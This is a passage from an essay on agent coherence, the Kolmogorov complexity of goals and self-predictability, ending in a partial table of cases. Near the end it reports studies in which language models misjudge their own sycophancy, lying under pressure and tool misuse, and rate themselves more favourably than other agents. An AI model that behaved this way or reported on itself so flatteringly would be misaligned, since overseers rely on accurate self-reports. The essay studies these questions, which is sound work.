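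|K_LISP(x) − K_Python(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is the *invariance theorem*, and it holds for any two ordinary general-purpose languages.

No program can calculate K for every string. Running all possible programs, shortest first, until one outputs x doesn't always work, because some programs never stop and no general test can identify them. We may therefore never know whether a shorter program would eventually have produced x.

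Bédard proves by contradiction that no cleverer method exists. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could calculate K. We could then write another program that goes through 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a number with a complexity above one million bits, and prints it. The new program would contain the old one, a few instructions and the figure "one million", which takes about 40 bits. It would be little more than 10,000 bits long, yet it would output a number that no program under a million bits can output. The proof formalizes Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that has only nineteen syllables.

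We can still find upper limits on K, because any program that outputs x is at least as long as the shortest one. Lower limits are harder to prove. Chaitin showed that for every consistent formal theory of mathematics there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove that any particular string has K greater than L, although all but finitely many strings do. We can therefore show that a goal is simple by writing a short program for it, but we may be unable to show that a given goal is complex.

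### Short goals and the choice of language

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes a 1965 passage in which Kolmogorov discusses the size of the constant. He doubted that anyone could single out one language without being arbitrary, but he expected description lengths in reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. His example was the text of *War and Peace*, for which a few hundred bits hardly matter.

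The choice of description language matters a great deal for a goal like "as many paperclips as possible", which may take only a few hundred bits to describe. Suppose one goal takes 40 bits in language L and 300 in language M, while another takes 300 in L and 40 in M. The invariance theorem permits both differences if its constant is 300, yet which goal is simpler depends on the language. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this a fundamental problem for short sequences, since for any sequence there is some machine on which it has minimal complexity. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that the constant can also be arbitrarily large.

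In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin calculated overheads for a machine he designed. On this machine, the shortest program for a string of n bits is at most 2n + 140 bits long. A second limit is n + 441 bits plus the complexity of the number n. For a string of 10 bits, the first limit is 160 bits, of which 140 are fixed overhead. For a string of 8,530 bits, the second limit is at most 9,139 bits, and the part beyond the string's own length is about 7% of that. These overheads affect short strings in the same way as the constant in the invariance theorem, though they are different quantities.

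The constant does more harm when an agent uses description lengths to decide what to believe. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI considers every computable environment and gives one of complexity K a weight of about 2^−K. An extra 300 bits divides an environment's weight by 2^300, or roughly 10^90. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitably chosen language makes AIXI follow any computable policy whose expected reward stays above a small threshold. The language gives a high weight to an environment in which any departure from the policy means zero reward forever. AIXI never departs from the policy, so it never finds out that the penalty isn't real.

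We could try to exclude such languages by requiring a short interpreter in some reference language, but then we have to choose the reference language, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. So calling a goal "simple" means little if it takes only a sentence or two to describe, unless we specify the language. A difference of many thousands of bits between the description lengths of two goals is more reliable, at least if nobody has rigged the language.

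### Goal, policy and world-model

Calling an agent simple may mean that its utility function has a short description, that its policy does, or that its utility function and the world-model it needs have a short description together. Any of these descriptions can be long while another is short.

An agent wants to get out of a corridor with 1,000 forks. At each fork one branch leads on and the other leads into a trap, and the builder decided which by tossing a coin. The agent's utility function is short, 1 for being outside and 0 for anything else. A policy that reliably gets it out has to specify left or right at every fork, which takes about 1,000 bits, because very few sequences of coin tosses have a much shorter program. With a map, however, the policy is just "take the branch that leads on". The *conditional complexity* K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given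 y as input. Here K(policy) is about 1,000 bits and K(policy|map) is very small, so the world-model, which is the map, accounts for nearly all the policy's length.

The length of a policy depends on which situations it has to cover. An agent might rank 1,000 items in a random order and be free to choose any one of them each day. Its policy is then to take the item it ranks first, and naming that item takes about 10 bits, whereas describing the full ranking takes thousands. If the agent instead had to choose from any pair that turned up, its policy would have to specify a choice for every pair and would be as long as the ranking.

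There is one firm connection between these lengths. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word *planner* for whatever turns an agent's goal into a policy, including the agent's biases and mistakes. If we have programs for the utility function, the world-model and the planner, we can combine them to compute the policy. So, apart from a small cost for joining the programs,

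K(policy) ≤ K(utility function) + K(world-model) + K(planner).

An agent with a short goal can therefore have a complex policy only if its world-model or planner is complex, as the world-model was in the corridor.

We can infer much less in the other direction, from policy to goal. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a reward function is usually much shorter than the policy it leads to, which is one reason researchers try to infer rewards from behaviour. But they also show that, as with whole histories, a reward function can be fitted to any policy by rewarding each action the policy takes and no other. A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces the policy. This reward function is about as long as the policy, so every short policy has a short reward function that fits it, whatever the agent's actual goal is.

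They use this recipe to test whether an observer could discover a person's goals by looking for the shortest pair of planner and reward that fits the person's behaviour. The pair from the recipe is close to the shortest possible in any reasonable language. So is a pair with a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner treat every reward as its opposite also leaves the behaviour unchanged, and adds a few bits to the description. The observer therefore can't tell from length whether someone is pursuing a goal or trying to avoid it and failing consistently.

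Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would accept as a true account of a person is longer than these, because it has to contain precise facts about human biases. This is a conjecture, and their support for it is mostly qualitative. But a pair and its reversal are equally long whether or not the conjecture is true, which is enough to show that we need some assumption besides simplicity to infer goals from behaviour.

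Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, similarly uses description length to decide which preferences to attribute to a pattern of cells in a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a collection of cells that change state by a fixed rule. Each candidate utility function ranks whole histories of the automaton. A function scores higher if the pattern is good at maximising it, but lower if it takes more symbols to state in a programming language. The length penalty is meant to screen out utility functions tailored to fit whatever the pattern does.

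If outcomes are histories of cells, however, even "get the apple" has a long description, because we have to define an apple as a pattern of cells. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) avoids this by defining the utility function as a procedure that the agent applies to a model it has learned from experience. If the model already includes a concept of apples, the procedure can be short. In the notation above, K(utility function|world-model) is then small even if K(utility function) is large. The risk is that errors in the model become errors in what the agent pursues.

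### Rankings of 1,000 items

We can calculate how much coherence simplifies an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent strictly prefers one item to the other in every pair from a set of 1,000 items. There are 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs, so if the preferences can follow any pattern, recording them takes 499,500 bits, one per pair.

If the preferences are transitive, they form a ranking. There are 1000! = 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 possible rankings, so we can number them all and identify the agent's ranking with log₂(1000!) ≈ 8,530 bits. Transitivity makes the description about 59 times shorter, reducing it from about 500 bits per item to 8.5.

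But the ranking still takes 8,530 bits, and hardly any ranking has a much shorter description. There are fewer than 2^8,500 programs shorter than 8,500 bits, and each outputs at most one ranking. Since there are 1000! rankings, fewer than one in 700 million has such a program. At 8 bits per character, a 60-character sentence takes 480 bits, so fewer than 1 in 2^8,000 rankings fit in one. Alphabetical order is one of these exceptions, and so is "cheapest first" if the world-model already includes the prices.

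The saving is larger for preferences over lotteries, but the conclusion is the same. There are infinitely many lotteries over 1,000 items, so an arbitrary table of preferences between them would be infinitely long. If the agent maximises expected utility, 1,000 numbers are enough, one for each item. At 20 bits each, they take about 20,000 bits and determine every preference except those between lotteries with very close expected utilities. Coherence explains why a utility function is so much shorter than a table of choices, but it doesn't explain why a goal would be short enough to fit in one sentence.

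Mandler's measure counts the yes-or-no criteria needed to reproduce a preference. Ten criteria are enough for any strict ranking of 1,000 items, because each can supply one binary digit of an item's position. Nine are too few, since they can separate only 512 items. Alphabetical order and a random order therefore both need ten. Kolmogorov complexity distinguishes them because it includes the length of the criteria's descriptions, and each criterion for a random order is close to an arbitrary list of items.

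### Running time and memory

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include a program's running time. The series for pi above is very short to state, but computing ten correct decimal places takes billions of terms, and each further place takes about ten times as many. Faster methods have longer programs.

A perfect policy for chess has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the rules, the aim of winning and an instruction to search every line of play to the end fit into a short program. But no computer could finish the search. A strong chess program has to move before the clock runs out, so it has to use a different policy, possibly with a much longer description. Anyone who argues that a capable agent will favour short descriptions therefore needs to explain why the agent wouldn't accept longer ones to save time.

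Levin complexity is one measure that counts both program length and running time. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, as Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff explain. Suppose one program has 200 bits and takes 2^40 steps, while another has 220 bits and takes 2^10 steps. The first is simpler under Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only length, but the second is simpler under Levin's measure, with a score of 230 compared with 240.

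An agent can also need far less memory to choose than to store its ranking. Suppose it goes through some of the 1,000 items one at a time and wants the best. Even if its ranking is random and takes 8,530 bits to store, the agent only has to keep track of the best item so far, which takes 10 bits.

Now suppose the items are 500 dishes, each in a large and a small portion. The agent prefers the large portion of any dish to the small one and has a preferential gap between different dishes. These preferences can be stated in a sentence. But if the agent follows Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down, it may need 500 bits of memory to track which large portions it has refused. Its goal has a far shorter description than the random ranking but requires fifty times as much working memory. Some economists measure this kind of requirement by the number of states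 in the smallest automaton that could make the choices.

### New words for an old goal

When an agent's world-model changes, it may also have to restate its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it may have no way to apply its old utility function.

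De Blanc's remedy is a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent evaluates a new state s by translating it and then applying the old utility function, U(φ(s)). In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it thinks has four squares, then learns that there are five. A computer search looked for translations that let each model predict the other as well as possible. The best one matched the ends of the corridors to each other and split the new middle square about equally between two old squares. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1, and every other square had 0. Translating a goal this way adds at most about K(φ) bits to its description. But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally practical for large models.

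The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that the pressure on intelligent agents to organise their beliefs would also push their goals towards simplicity. A critic disagreed, arguing that a better world-model can shorten the description of a goal without making the goal itself simpler. The critic imagined an AI that lacks the concept of evenness and has to pick a number from 1 to 10, which it wants to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. After an upgrade gives it the concept, it can restate its goal as "pick an even number". The new statement is shorter, but the AI accepts exactly the same numbers as before.

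The critic is right about this case, and Kolmogorov complexity makes the point more precise. In a fixed language, the set {2, 4, 6, 8, 10} has the same complexity before and after the upgrade. The upgrade shortens only the set's description given the agent's vocabulary, and not by much, because ten yes-or-no answers, one for each number from 1 to 10, already describe the set in 10 bits. If the numbers ran to a million, the answers would take a million bits, and a rule for evenness would save nearly all of them.

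The example also depends on the range staying fixed. If someone adds 11 and 12 to the options, "even" includes 12 but the original list does not. An agent that has replaced its list with the word "even" will now accept 12, which it would have rejected before. A shorter description can therefore match the old goal on every familiar case and differ from it on a new one.

Ngo replied with the example of someone who believes that the earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. After learning that the earth is round, this person could express the original goal faithfully only with a very long description of a world in which known physics is wrong and photographs from space are fakes. Ngo thinks it would be more natural to adapt the goal to something simple in the new world-model, such as going into space, reaching the poles or pushing back the frontiers of exploration. The goal itself would then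 have changed.

This shows that some goals don't translate neatly, but not that a preference for short descriptions would produce any of these replacements. If the person now ranks only situations that are possible on a round earth, none of them involves reaching an edge, so the old goal gives them all the same utility. A constant utility function is about as short as a utility function can be, so shortness alone would favour having no goal over going into space. A faithful translation is long only if the person still wants to rank situations they now consider impossible. To choose between space and the poles, the person would have to consider what they had hoped to find at the edge.

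Ngo's other example, a goal about air, is clearer. Someone who once thought of air as a basic substance learns that it is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. They could keep the old goal, but they would have to decide how far the proportions, pressure and temperature can vary before something stops being air. Or they could switch to the simpler concept of a gas. The old goal can be translated faithfully, but the translation is longer than the replacement, so the person has to either accept a longer description or lose part of the original goal. If they wanted air to breathe, the shorter goal would leave out what they needed, because a room full of argon would satisfy it even though they would suffocate there.

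## Self-predictability: how well an agent can forecast what it will do

An agent can state its goal in a sentence and still be unsure what it will do next, so we have to measure self-predictability from its forecasts. Suppose the agent gives every option a probability before each decision. If it then takes an option it gave probability p, its *surprise* is −log₂ p bits, which is 0 if it was sure of that option and grows as p falls. We measure self-predictability as the average surprise per decision, and a lower average means the agent predicts itself better. As Levine explains, developers train language models to minimise the same quantity, the average surprise at the next word or word fragment in human text.

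If the agent decides by tossing a fair coin, the best it can do is give each option a probability of 1/2, which costs 1 bit per decision. Now suppose it forecasts a two-way choice with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. Its average surprise is

0.95 × (−log₂ 0.95) + 0.05 × (−log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

If it were right just as often but claimed to be 99.9% sure, its average would rise to 0.50 bits. Uncertainty it couldn't remove with the information it had accounts for 0.29 bits of this, and overconfidence accounts for the other 0.21. An agent that takes an option it gave zero probability has an infinite average surprise.

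As with the fruit agent's forecasts, a score means little without the distance ahead and the level of detail, and it also depends on how much computing the agent may use. Suppose a strong chess program correctly assigns a 99% chance to beating a beginner. Its expected log loss for forecasting the result is about 0.08 bits. Before the game, it may only be able to narrow its twentieth move to eight equally likely candidates, which gives a loss of 3 bits. Adding detail to a forecast never reduces the loss, because the chance of a particular result and a particular move together can't be higher than the chance of the result alone.

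The program's move is hard to forecast partly because the beginner's moves are uncertain. We can remove this source of uncertainty by waiting until the twentieth move and giving the program the position. With a hundredth of its usual computing time, it might narrow the choice to two equally likely moves, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty. With its full computing time, a deterministic program can identify the move it will play, reducing the uncertainty to 0, but this takes all the computation needed to choose the move.

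### Forecasts by the agent and by other people

We can score an outside observer's forecasts in the same way, and the observer's score can be very different from the agent's. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, describes studying the menu at a restaurant he visited regularly for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always ordering the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order. If the menu had 16 dishes and they all seemed equally likely to Lloyd, his forecast had a log loss of 4 bits and his wife's had a log loss of almost zero.

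An agent can also be better at predicting itself than others are at predicting it. Someone who has secretly decided to open with rock in a game of rock, paper, scissors needs almost no further information to forecast the move, while an opponent who knows nothing about them needs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A thermostat is an extreme case of Lloyd's situation. It has two internal states and anyone can predict it from the temperature, but it can't forecast anything, including itself. Showing that an agent is easy to predict therefore doesn't show that it can predict itself.

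### Three routes to an accurate forecast

An agent can predict itself with the least effort by using a short, accurate model of its own behaviour. If Lloyd had noticed that he always orders the rellenos, he could have predicted his order as easily as his wife could. Such a model takes little memory and almost no time to use. It works only if the agent's behaviour has a pattern that is quick to apply, and it fails when a new situation breaks the pattern, for example when the restaurant runs out of chiles.

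An agent without such a pattern can run its own decision procedure in advance. The chess program does this when it searches the position with its full thinking time. The forecast is right if the procedure is deterministic and receives the same inputs both times. But forecasting this way takes about as much computation as making the decision. For choices far ahead, the agent also has to guess the inputs or repeat the procedure for every situation that might arise.

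The remaining way for an agent to predict its own behavior is to make a forecast and then follow it. Someone who says "I'll have the salad" and keeps to it has made a correct forecast without studying their own habits or simulating their deliberation. This takes almost no effort and works for choices the agent has never faced, but the agent must be able to do what it forecasts and not change its mind.

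### Intention as a self-fulfilling belief

The philosopher David Velleman built a theory of intention on this last route. Holton's summary in *Free Will XV* is that an intention is an agent's belief that it will do something as a result of having that belief. The diner who intends to have the salad believes "I will have the salad", and this belief leads to the order. In Velleman's account, the belief leads to action because people want to know what they are doing, and this desire disposes them to do what they expect to do.

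On this theory, the diner could say either "I'll have the salad" or "I'll have the soup" before ordering and be right, even though the two statements contradict each other. Believing either one would make it true. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*, and it doesn't require the future to be causally open. Even if the laws of nature already determine that the diner will have the soup, it can still be true that they would have had the salad if they had expected to.

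One objection is that an agent must settle what to do before it can predict what it will do. When a diner tells the waiter "I'll have the salad", the sentence is both an order and a prediction, but the prediction depends on the order. Until something settles what the diner will eat, the belief has no subject and no evidence. Even if the belief becomes justified as soon as it forms, the diner had no justification for forming it. On this view an intention must have two parts, one that settles what to do and another that reports it, and only the second is a belief.

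A belief can be true even if it causes the fact that makes it true, though a stronger form of the objection sometimes denies this. If depositors expect a bank to fail and all withdraw their money, their expectation causes the failure and is still true. The objection about justification is harder to answer with this example, because the depositors had each other's fear as evidence. But a diner who first decides and then forecasts from the decision will be as accurate as one whose intention is itself a belief. The dispute therefore matters for what an intention is but doesn't affect the diner's score in bits.

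*Active inference*, a related idea in neuroscience, treats a goal as a prediction that the agent works to make true. In Levine's example, a creature that strongly expects a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. If it used its own forecasts as its goal and tried only to avoid surprise, it would do best in a dark, quiet room where nothing happens. The theory avoids this by keeping the goal separate from the forecast and adding a value for gaining information. As in the dark room, someone who never gets out of bed may score close to 0 bits, so two agents' scores can be used to compare their self-knowledge only if the agents face similar decisions.

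### When the forecast changes the choice

Suppose an agent must go left or right and always does the opposite of what it forecast. If it gives left a probability of 1/2 or more, it goes right, and otherwise it goes left. It always takes an option it gave a probability of at most 1/2, so its surprise is at least 1 bit every time. This is at least as bad as the coin toss, even though the agent is deterministic. An observer who can read its forecast can predict its action perfectly, with 0 bits of surprise. More computing wouldn't help the agent, because it would also do the opposite of any revised forecast.

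Most reactions to a forecast are milder. Let f(q) be the chance that an agent does something after forecasting it with probability q. A student who expects to work tonight may become complacent, with f(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q. The chance that the student works is only 45% after a forecast of 90%, but it is 60% after a forecast of 60%, so that forecast is calibrated even though it influences the outcome. Whenever f is continuous, at least one forecast matches the chance it produces. The agent that does the opposite of what it forecasts has no such forecast because its f jumps from 1 to 0 at q = 1/2. Velleman's diner has at least two, since f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, and can choose between them.

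### Lloyd's limit on forecasting decisions

Lloyd uses the same reversal to prove a limit on all general methods of forecasting. The proof starts with a numbered list of every possible *decider*, a program that answers yes or no to a question. Each decider has a time limit T, which depends on the lengths of its description and the question. If it hasn't answered by then, its answer counts as "no". A general forecasting method is a program that takes the number of any decider d and any question k, and works out d's answer to k.

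Suppose all deciders that finish within time T are numbered, and a general method can always forecast their answers within T as well. We could then build a decider g that, on question k, forecasts decider k's answer to question k and gives the opposite. Because g also finishes within T, it has one of these numbers. When given its own number as the question, g would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So any general method must take longer than T to forecast some decisions, and therefore longer than the decider takes to make them.

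A correct general method does exist. Hartmanis and Stearns, the computer scientists whose technique Lloyd applies, showed that computing g takes time at most proportional to T². Without a time limit, no program can tell for every decider whether it will ever reach a decision. Lloyd also applies the argument to a decider that can simulate any program, including itself, and concludes that such a decider takes longer to simulate its own decision than to make it.

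*Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes Lloyd's broader conclusion that a decider cannot know its decision beforehand without in effect simulating the whole process. If this is a claim about every decision, it goes well beyond the proof, which shows only that no single method is fast for all deciders and all questions. Some decisions are easy to forecast, as Lloyd's lunch order was. A decider that counts to a million and then answers "yes" takes a million steps, but anyone who has read its program can forecast the answer just as easily.

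The result also doesn't rule out other kinds of fast forecast. A method may be fast if it sometimes gives no answer or a wrong one, and Lloyd notes that better methods can have lower failure rates. A coarse forecast, such as the chess program's forecast that it will win, may take little computation even when an exact one takes a lot. An agent that decided yesterday and will stick to its decision only has to look it up.

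Lloyd adds that people tend to blame unpredictable behaviour on irrationality, whereas rational, step-by-step reasoning is provably unpredictable. But the proof applies to any decider that a computer can simulate, even one with foolish rules. It shows that rationality can't guarantee self-prediction, though it gives no reason to think that becoming more rational makes an agent harder to predict.

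### Versions of AIXI that predict themselves

The ideal agent AIXI, which weighs every computable environment by its simplicity, has a more basic problem with self-prediction because it treats itself as separate from its environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI doesn't meet even the weak standard of computability that it requires of environments. It therefore doesn't consider worlds containing another AIXI, and the usual proofs that it performs well don't apply there.

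One remedy gives the agents a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It avoids the contradiction in Lloyd's argument by answering at random in borderline cases. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies the oracle to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If both players use the oracle and learn from experience, their play in the repeated game eventually comes close to an equilibrium, in which neither can gain much by changing strategy. In a single round, the equilibrium is for each player to show each side half of the time. The agent that defies its own forecast is in effect playing this game against itself, and the oracle in effect lets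 it toss a coin when its forecast is exactly 1/2.

Another version, Self-AIXI, learns a model of itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It gives a weight to each policy it might be following and, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, updates each weight by how well that policy predicted its actions. Suppose it starts with equal weights on two policies, one that gives 90% probability to each action it goes on to take and one that gives 50%. After ten actions, the first policy has (0.9/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 357 times the weight of the second.

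AIXI plans by searching through all possible sequences of future actions. Self-AIXI instead looks one step ahead. For each action it could take now, it estimates the reward that would follow if it then behaved as its self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. A good self-forecast saves it most of the work of planning. But if the best action differs from the one the self-model predicted, the agent has to update the self-model to match its new behaviour. Self-AIXI is still an idealisation, since it needs a universal mixture of environments that no real computer could evaluate in full.

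### Does deliberation rule out prediction?

Some philosophers think an agent cannot, or should not, forecast a choice while making it. Isaac Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn had argued for a similar view in 1977. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* sets out the argument using the example of someone who is deciding whether to get up and thinks they will probably stay in bed.

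Suppose an agent treats the forecast that they will probably stay in bed as a reason to get up. If it persuades them, they will have to lower the probability of staying in bed, and their reason for getting up disappears. The forecast is no better as a reason to stay. They believe the choice is up to them, so they can overturn the forecast, and it gives them no reason either way. White accepts this argument but points out that it only shows the probability of a choice to be irrelevant to making that same choice. The agent can still use forecasts of later choices.

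Levi's stronger claim is that a deliberating agent can't assign probabilities to its options. One argument for this uses bets, which are a standard way to measure probabilities. Suppose the person in bed can pay £10 for a bet that returns £100 if they get up. They can buy the bet and then get up to win it. Their willingness to bet therefore depends on how much they value the money and staying in bed, and doesn't reveal a forecast of whether they will get up. Defenders of Levi's claim infer that the person has no such forecast.

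James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek all challenge the strong claim. Joyce argues that bets are a faulty measure of belief, and that an agent's beliefs about its own acts help to cause those acts even though they don't justify them. His criticism of bets seems right. A homeowner may have an opinion about the risk of fire, but an insurer can't measure it by offering very generous cover, because the homeowner could buy the cover and burn the house down.

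*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) offers a more direct counterexample. In it, your best friend is sure that you will decide to adopt a child, and you trust your friend's judgement so completely that you are certain you will. But you still have to decide, because you don't yet see the reasons the way your friend expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to suspend your belief in the forecast, and your confidence in your friend may even grow.

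Hieronymi explains this by separating the question of whether you *will* adopt, which you answer with evidence, from the question of whether *to* adopt, which you answer with reasons in favour of adopting. Being certain of an outcome is also different from being unable to affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness whatever they do, so they can't affect the outcome even though it is uncertain. In the adoption case, the outcome is certain but still depends on your decision. This makes the strong claim hard to defend, but the weaker point about relevance still holds. Self-AIXI is consistent with that point, because it uses its self-model to forecast the actions that will follow each option and ignores how likely it was to pick that option.

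### Planning around one's own failings

Forecasts of later choices are useful because people often do things they know they shouldn't. In one of White's examples, you ought to call your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel. Suppose a kind call is worth 10, an email 3 and a cruel call −20. If p is the chance you will be kind, calling is better than emailing only when 10p − 20(1 − p) > 3, which means p must be above about 77%.

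Berislav Marušić objects that this kind of reasoning evades responsibility, because it treats something that is up to you as though you could only predict it. White replies that you can accept full responsibility for whatever you say on the phone and still recognise that a resolution you make today may not last through the call. Expecting to fail also doesn't always excuse someone from trying. White imagines a criminal outside a police station who expects that if he goes in to confess, he will lose his nerve and walk out. Confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway.

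White thinks this kind of simple calculation permits too much. For example, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal a friend's secret sooner or later, so he reveals it now, while it will make him popular. Given his forecast, waiting would only lose him the popularity. White proposes a rule against opportunism, under which people may not use a predicted failing to gain something they would have had to give up if they were better. Pierre would not break this rule if he revealed the secret now to avoid revealing it later, when it would hurt his friend more.

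Hieronymi agrees about both cases but thinks the first Pierre is at fault because of the reasons he acts on. This Pierre already thinks popularity would be a bad reason to betray a friend later, but he acts on it today. The second Pierre acts to protect his friend, a reason he would still endorse if he could rely on himself. This seems the better explanation, because both men treat the same weakness as a fact to plan around. An accurate self-forecast is useful to both, but it doesn't determine what they should do. The same is true of agents whose preferences predictably reverse over time.

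### Do language models predict themselves better than others do?

Researchers have begun to measure self-prediction in language models, mostly by accuracy rather than in bits. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models hypothetical questions about their own answers, such as what the second letter of their answer would be if they had to continue a series of animals, or whether they would choose the option that brings in more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then gave them the tasks themselves to see what they did.

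Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time, which was about as good as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, it reached 49.4% on kinds of task that it hadn't seen in training. To find out whether it had only learned from the examples, the researchers trained Llama 70B on the same kind of data about GPT-4o, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy. In the reverse test, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. Training on more examples didn't close the gap between self-prediction and prediction by another model.

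The trained models could also partly predict how much their own answers varied. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". Llama's average error on such probabilities fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7 after it was trained to predict itself, while another model trained to predict Llama had an error of 21.3 points. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without any further self-prediction training. Its forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

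They suggest that the models take the second route above, simulating their answer internally and then reading off the property in question. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs that they couldn't simulate in one step, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. The advantage also vanished when forecasting whether a model would change its answer under pressure from a user. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for Llama itself.

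*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models without any special training. In one task, models predicted a particular word of their own reply, from the first to the tenth, and scored between 38.2% and 60.4%. In another, they predicted which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were, so it could partly predict where its reasoning would lead. Across all the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This comparison is weaker than Binder and colleagues' because the other models had not trained on examples of the target model's behaviour.

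*Would this change your answer?* (2026) restored that control and found no advantage. The study trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how each model behaves. Both improved substantially, but neither judged claims about itself better than the other model did after training on the same data. These are small models, and the claims described more complicated behavior than the second letter of an answer, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

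Researchers also disagree about whether successful self-prediction amounts to introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Binder and colleagues' models had access to something an outsider lacked. But they argue that real introspection also requires a model to represent its own internal states *as* its states, and that a model can simulate an answer without doing this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models are better at modelling themselves than others, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of their own processing. Self-predictability as defined here requires only accurate forecasts, so an agent can achieve it by simulating itself.

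### From single answers to general tendencies

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models could forecast how they tend to behave, as distinct from how they would answer a particular question. It used nine sets of tasks, which covered sycophancy, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and other behaviour. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model had to forecast how often it would give up a correct exam answer when the user pushed back, and its forecast for each school subject was compared with the measured rate. Blandfort and Pawar tested six small to medium-sized models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the leading models both with and without reasoning.

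They scored each forecast by its correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation:

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own measured record on related cases | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
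| Other models' forecasts about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models predicted behaviour better when given more information, but not when asked about themselves. Their answers fitted their own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model's record to a separate model acting as an analyst, the analyst made better use of it than the model did, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. Using the word "you" did clearly make the answers more flattering. On tasks where a high rate was harmful, models put their own rates about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

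The scores were low even though there was distinctive behaviour to predict. On some tasks, such as following company policy while handling a customer's request, most of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model. The leading models did not do detectably better, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were drawing on a general picture of how AI assistants behave. In terms of the three routes, each had a short model of AI assistants in general but needed one of itself.

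Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting its own single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its reports and its general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model works out a single answer whenever it processes the question, so training only has to teach it to report that answer, whereas a tendency across many situations exists only as the model's policy and isn't computed in any single step of processing.

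Training a model directly on records of its tendencies improved its forecasts on the type of task it was trained on, but helped little elsewhere. The training also changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict. Gemma-4-31B hardly changed, so its forecasts stayed close to the truth after one round. Llama changed the most, so its forecasts partly described its behaviour before training. A second round could correct them but might change the behaviour again, so the forecasts become fully accurate only if such training eventually stops changing the model's behaviour.

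## Cases where one property holds without the others

An agent can have or lack each of the three properties, and at least one possible agent fits each of the eight combinations.

| Coherent | Simple | Self-predictable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | *Money lover*: takes the larger of two sums |
| Yes | Yes | No | *Hash seeker*: searches for an input that a scrambling function turns into a string starting with 32 zeros |
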